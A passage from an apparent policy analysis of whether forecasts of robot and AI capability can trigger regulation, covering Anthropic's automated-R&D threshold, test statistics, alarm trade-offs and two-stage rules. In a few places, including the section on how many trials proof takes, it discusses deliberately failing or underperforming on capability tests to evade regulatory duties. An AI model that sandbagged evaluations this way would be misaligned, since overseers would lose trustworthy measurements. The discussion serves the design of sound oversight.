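The measured acceleration was also very close to the threshold. In August, Anthropic estimated it at less than a factor of two. METR had access to a private version of that report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97, Zinner reports. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had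 not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the error in either number, so noise would have decided whether a strict rule based only on observation was triggered.

Crossing the threshold mostly triggers steps that Anthropic has set for itself. It intends to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the logs, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish reports for outside review. It also lists stricter measures that it thinks the whole industry should take, but says it can't commit to them on its own. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace with development. The policy doesn't include a pause among its steps for this threshold,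 so the pause looks like a separate decision.

Outsiders can check very little of the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts of how future models would perform. The filing doesn't name the future models, or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when. Without a date, it is hard to see how a later measurement could show the forecast was wrong.

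## Whether robot forecasts can set a regulatory trigger

Anthropic wrote its own threshold and decided that a forecast had met it. A government that set a similar threshold for robots would be regulating companies that might prefer not to be covered, and that would hold most of the data behind the forecast.

### The case for acting early

The main reason to act on a forecast is that governments are slow. The EU adopted its Machinery Regulation in June 2023, and most of it applies only from January 2027. Over three and a half years, robot datasets would grow about elevenfold if they doubled every year and 128-fold if they doubled every six months. If a legislature started work only when a robot first showed a worrying ability, much more capable robots could be on sale by the time its rule took effect.

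Regulators also need people and test methods. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, found few reliable benchmarks for robots, no certification process for robots that move freely through homes and workplaces, and no agreement on which regulator should run such a process. They think it is unrealistic to expect today's consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locking mechanisms, to evaluate these robots. *ARC* (2026) listed several standards projects on robot performance but found that none produced a certificate that a hospital or regulator could rely on.

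Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides governance lag into three parts: the time before anyone can see what robots are doing to work, the time institutions then take to respond, and the time before help reaches the people affected. The first part can be long because robots often take over tasks before whole jobs. If they start moving goods around a warehouse while people keep picking and packing, employment statistics may not change. Liu also expects improvements to spread quickly through software updates once many robots share the same model. But he acknowledges that most such robots are still in research, pilots or early commercial use, and that installation and safety certification slow their adoption. That gives governments some time to respond to effects on jobs, but less for misuse, which might require only one robot.

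In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) would use forecasts mainly for preparation. They want safety measures to be guided by demonstrated AI abilities, and help for workers to be guided by observed changes in wages and employment. But retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to build, so governments have to start before those changes appear. Forecasts can help governments decide when to start, even if they later rely on measurements to decide when to use the programmes.

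### The case against

A company that has to forecast its own robots' progress can choose among the curves that fit its data. Xiaomi's published results fit both a curve that reaches 90% success and one that never does. If a regulatory duty depended on the forecast, the company would have a reason to choose the second curve, and an official would struggle to show that it was wrong.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, raise the same problem with limits on estimated risk, which give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. They suggest bringing in outside assessors or having regulators check the estimates. Checking a robot forecast would require the raw test scores and details of the training data, which companies like Generalist have not published. Koessler and colleagues also point out that neither side has all the information, because companies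 know what their models can do and governments know more about who might misuse them.

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a threshold for one field makes sense only if scaling laws hold in that field and the threshold covers a manageable number of developers. They were unsure whether scaling laws hold for specialised biological models, partly because those models depend so much on data quality. Robot models have a similar problem, since the scaling exponent for inserting a peg depends heavily on the clearance between peg and hole.

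A regulatory trigger can do harm by applying too early or by missing systems it should cover. Sarma and colleagues note that premature rules can favour large companies, which can afford to comply, and discourage research, with no way to count how much was lost. They also warn that the danger of being unprepared, taken to extremes, can justify almost any precaution. But a trigger based on robot data would miss a system like Auriga, which needs no robot demonstrations.

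Some proposals use rules that don't depend on predicting a date. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes "if-then" thresholds, which specify in advance who will act and how if a model gains some dangerous ability, whenever that happens. But someone still has to decide when to hire and train those people, and that decision depends on a guess about timing.

### What a trigger could measure

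Heim and Koessler ranked eleven possible measures for regulating general-purpose AI. They preferred training compute as a first filter because developers can calculate it before training, outsiders can check it, and using less of it usually makes the model worse. They judged capability tests to be a better guide to risk but easier to game.

Compute looks less useful for robots. The table gives rough judgements based on the robot experiments.

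| Measure | How well it tracks robot ability | Cost | How a company could game it | When it is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Poorly | Low | Build on a model that someone else trained | Before training |
| Hours of robot data | Poorly, unless the variety is similar | Low to count, high to audit | Add or remove repetitive recordings | Before training |
| Action-prediction error | Fairly well within one training recipe, poorly between recipes | Low | Choose which recordings to test on | After training |
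| Success on a fixed set of tasks | Well, for those tasks | High | Practise the test tasks, or fail on purpose | Before release |
| Failure rate in the field | Well, for work that robots already do | Moderate, if operators keep logs | Leave out remote help | After release |
| Number of robots deployed | Hardly at all, though it shows how many people they could affect | Low | Split a fleet between companies | After release |

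Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the compute used in pretraining, because later training usually adds about 1%. The exception they found was Swift, a small robotics model that used about twice as much compute in later training as in pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that compute thresholds will become less effective as pretraining loses importance. If developers increasingly improve robots through practice in simulation, a threshold that counts only pretraining could leave out most of the training compute.

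Hours of data are easy to manipulate. Lin and colleagues' pouring robot did about as well with 400 demonstrations as with 6,400 from the same places, so a company could multiply its hours to impress investors without improving its robot. It could also delete fifteen sixteenths of such a dataset to avoid a legal duty, with little loss of performance. Counting distinct rooms and objects would help, but an inspector would have to examine the recordings to check the count.

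A count of hours of data also leaves out whatever a robot learned in other ways. *Seven Sources of Physical AI Capability Formation* (2026) recommends that regulators separately examine the sources of a robot's abilities, including any simulators used, and the limits on what it may do once deployed.

**A fixed set of tasks** measures ability more directly, but the average score can hide a change in the one ability that matters. Suppose a regulator worries about only one of a test's 50 tasks, opening a locked door. If the robot goes from never opening the door to always opening it, and nothing else changes, the average rises by two percentage points. With 10 trials per task, the margin of error on the average is about four points, so the change could easily go unnoticed. Dyna's aggregate score, for example, gave little sign that its robot had suddenly learned to turn a key in a lockbox.

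A rule should therefore set a separate threshold for each worrying task, which requires more trials per task. *RoboLab* (2026) calculates that 10 trials of a task leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way when success is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task.

Regulators could also look for early signs of a dangerous ability. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes standard tests for the smaller abilities that a dangerous one depends on. Opening a lock, for example, might depend on finding the keyhole, inserting the key and turning it. A robot that can do the first two gives regulators some warning without their having to extrapolate a scaling curve. But the warning could be short if a change of method, such as better control software, brings several of these abilities at once.

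Measurements taken after release come too late to prevent the first harm, but they suit rules about jobs. Liu argues that counting robots isn't enough because the count doesn't show which tasks have shifted from people to robots. He suggests that large warehouse operators report how long their robots run and how many hours people work on the same tasks. In his example, a review would start if robot hours rose by more than 20% in a year while worker hours on those tasks fell by more than 10%. He presents these thresholds as illustrations and has not tested them. Still, unlike curves of robot ability, the reported hours measure the effect that the rule is about.

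### How many trials proof takes

If a robot's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), robot researchers often run only 10 to 60 trials. Even 60 successes in a row show only that the failure rate is below about 5%.

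Showing that a robot fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 trials if it never fails, but 473 if it fails once. Even a robot that truly fails 0.5% of the time, half the allowed rate, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

These numbers apply to one task in one setting. Suppose a regulator wants results for 20 tasks in 10 kinds of home, and each trial takes two minutes, including the time to put everything back.

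| Claim to prove | Trials per task and setting | Trials in total | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | about 60,000 | 2,000 hours |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 600,000 | 20,000 hours |

At $100 an hour for the robot and tester, the first row would cost about $200,000 and the second about $2 million. A company that spends tens of millions on data could afford either. Repeating the tests after every software update would be much harder, since the second row's 20,000 hours would take one robot almost seven years of eight-hour days.

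The trials also have to be independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated test in which robots do one job after another without a reset, warns that each job depends on how earlier ones left the workspace. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar point about new objects, where the number of objects matters more than the number of trials. If a robot handles 10 mugs perfectly, 30 times each, a tester can be 95% confident only that it would handle at least 74% of similar mugs.

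Better methods can somewhat reduce the number of real trials needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that this kind of pairing can reduce the number of real trials by up to a quarter if the simulation closely matches reality, but not at all if it doesn't. Scoring partial progress reduces the number of trials needed to compare two robots by about 45%, but a rule about finishing a task still requires evidence of how often the robot finishes.

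This arithmetic suits a safety permit, where the company wants its robot to succeed. If success triggered a regulatory duty instead, a company could make its robot fail once in 299 trials, and the tester could no longer conclude that the failure rate was below 1%. Heim and Koessler note that developers could deliberately underperform on capability tests. A lower threshold is harder to evade this way. If the duty applied at 50% success, a robot capable of 90% would have to fail more than 40 of every 100 trials on purpose, which an inspector would be more likely to notice.

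A regulator may also want evidence that a robot can't do something. Twenty-nine attempts without a success show that the success rate is below 10%, and 299 show that it is below 1%, but only for the instructions and software that the tester tried.

### False alarms and late alarms

Suppose an agency is worried about robots that can do a particular job, and forecasts that robots will be able to do it when the largest dataset reaches 1 million hours. The forecast's 90% interval runs from about 316,000 to 3.16 million hours. This tenfold interval would be unusually narrow, and far narrower than the one for Xiaomi's robots.

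The largest dataset doubles every year. The agency needs one year after the trigger to hire testers and prepare a laboratory. The trigger comes too late if robots gain the ability within that year, and it is a false alarm if they still lack the ability three years after it.

The interval spans a factor of ten, or 3.32 doublings, so it extends 1.66 doublings either side of the central estimate. If the forecast errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way. One standard deviation is therefore about one doubling, or one year.

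| Dataset size at the trigger | Chance of a late alarm | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million hours | 84% | under 1% |
| 500,000 hours | 50% | 2% |
| 250,000 hours | 16% | 16% |
| 125,000 hours | 2% | 50% |

A trigger at the central estimate is nearly always late because it leaves no time to prepare. At 250,000 hours, the agency has about a one in three chance of a false or late alarm. Where to set the trigger depends on which mistake is worse, and Koessler and colleagues treat this as a value judgement that more data can't settle. If both mistakes are equally bad, 250,000 hours is the best of the four triggers. If a late alarm is ten times as bad as a false one, 125,000 hours is better, even though half of the alarms at that level would be false.

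The percentages also depend on assumptions that could easily change:

- If data doubles every six months instead of every year, the chance of a late alarm at 250,000 hours rises from 16% to 50%, because the agency's year of preparation now covers two doublings.
- If a better method cuts the data needed to a fifth, as the largest backbone did on one set of tasks in the ScaleVLA experiments, the chance of a late alarm rises to about 90%.
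- If there is a 20% chance that an error floor keeps robots from ever reaching the required ability this way, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 33%.

An agency could revise the trigger as it learned more, but each revision would take time, and companies would meanwhile plan around the old number.

### Testing first, restrictions later

A two-stage rule could limit the harm from false alarms at these error rates. A forecast would require only testing and reporting, and restrictions would depend on how the robot did in the tests. The agency in the example could then set its first trigger at 125,000 hours. It would have an even chance of requiring tests too early, but a false alarm wouldn't keep a harmless product off the market.

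Heim and Koessler support this structure for compute, arguing that crude measures should bring light duties and that better measures can justify heavier ones. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a wide gap between the abilities developers must report and those that would pause their work. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) has a "yellow line", which brings stricter testing, before a "red line". All three proposals concern general AI models, and their first stage relies on something developers can measure or test. They therefore support having two stages more than they support using a forecast for the first.

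The first stage may not need a forecast. Perlo and colleagues want governments to require safety evaluations before robots go into public use, with different tests for a toy and a driverless limousine. If every robot needs testing, a forecast is useful mainly for deciding how many testers to hire and which tests to develop first. A wrong forecast would then waste some of the agency's money but impose no duty on anyone.

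A data trigger would be easier on small developers. At about $100 an hour, 125,000 hours of recordings cost $12.5 million, which most university laboratories and young companies can't afford. But the trigger would exempt a small team that connected a powerful general-purpose model to a robot arm. Testing based on a robot's intended use would cover that team, so it seems the better first stage for products, and forecasts could be kept for planning.

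The second stage has its own delays. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, modelled how long testers might take to notice that an AI system has crossed a threshold. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, their formula becomes:

chance of detection = 1 − e^(−r × d)

Here d is how far the system has passed the threshold, and r is the sensitivity of the tests. Suppose d counts doublings of data. With r = 1, testers have an 86% chance of noticing that the system has passed the threshold by the time data has doubled twice. With r = 0.5, they need four doublings for the same chance, which adds a year if data doubles every six months. Bova and colleagues recommend developing some tests near the current level of ability and some well beyond it. Their model places all dangers on a single scale, which fits robots badly because a robot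 can be poor at precise work and good at following open-ended instructions.

A robot can also gain an ability after it is sold. If restrictions apply only at the point of sale, a software update could bring thousands of installed robots past the threshold at once. The second stage would have to cover updates, but testing each one fully would be expensive. A regulator could require a short test of the worrying tasks for every update and full testing only after a major change, though someone would have to define a major change.

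There is also disagreement about whether crossing a threshold should have automatic consequences. Sarma and colleagues are wary of such "trip wires" because AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones without any dramatic change in policy, and because the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold is a sharp cutoff. For example, a robot that succeeds in 49% of trials is about as dangerous as one that succeeds in 51%.

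Koessler and colleagues also want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, at least until risk estimates improve. But they give a good reason to fix a threshold in advance: a company with a finished product has a strong incentive to decide that its risk is acceptable. Test results are often ambiguous enough for a company to argue this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 several developers reported that new models had set off early-warning alerts or said they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

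The two positions are easier to reconcile if testing and reporting are triggered differently from restrictions. Testing and reporting could start automatically, since a mistake would do fairly little harm. Officials could then have a fixed deadline to impose restrictions based on the results or publish their reasons for not doing so, with temporary limits on the robot if the tests were inconclusive. Companies would still lobby over the decision, but they would be arguing about test results the agency had seen.
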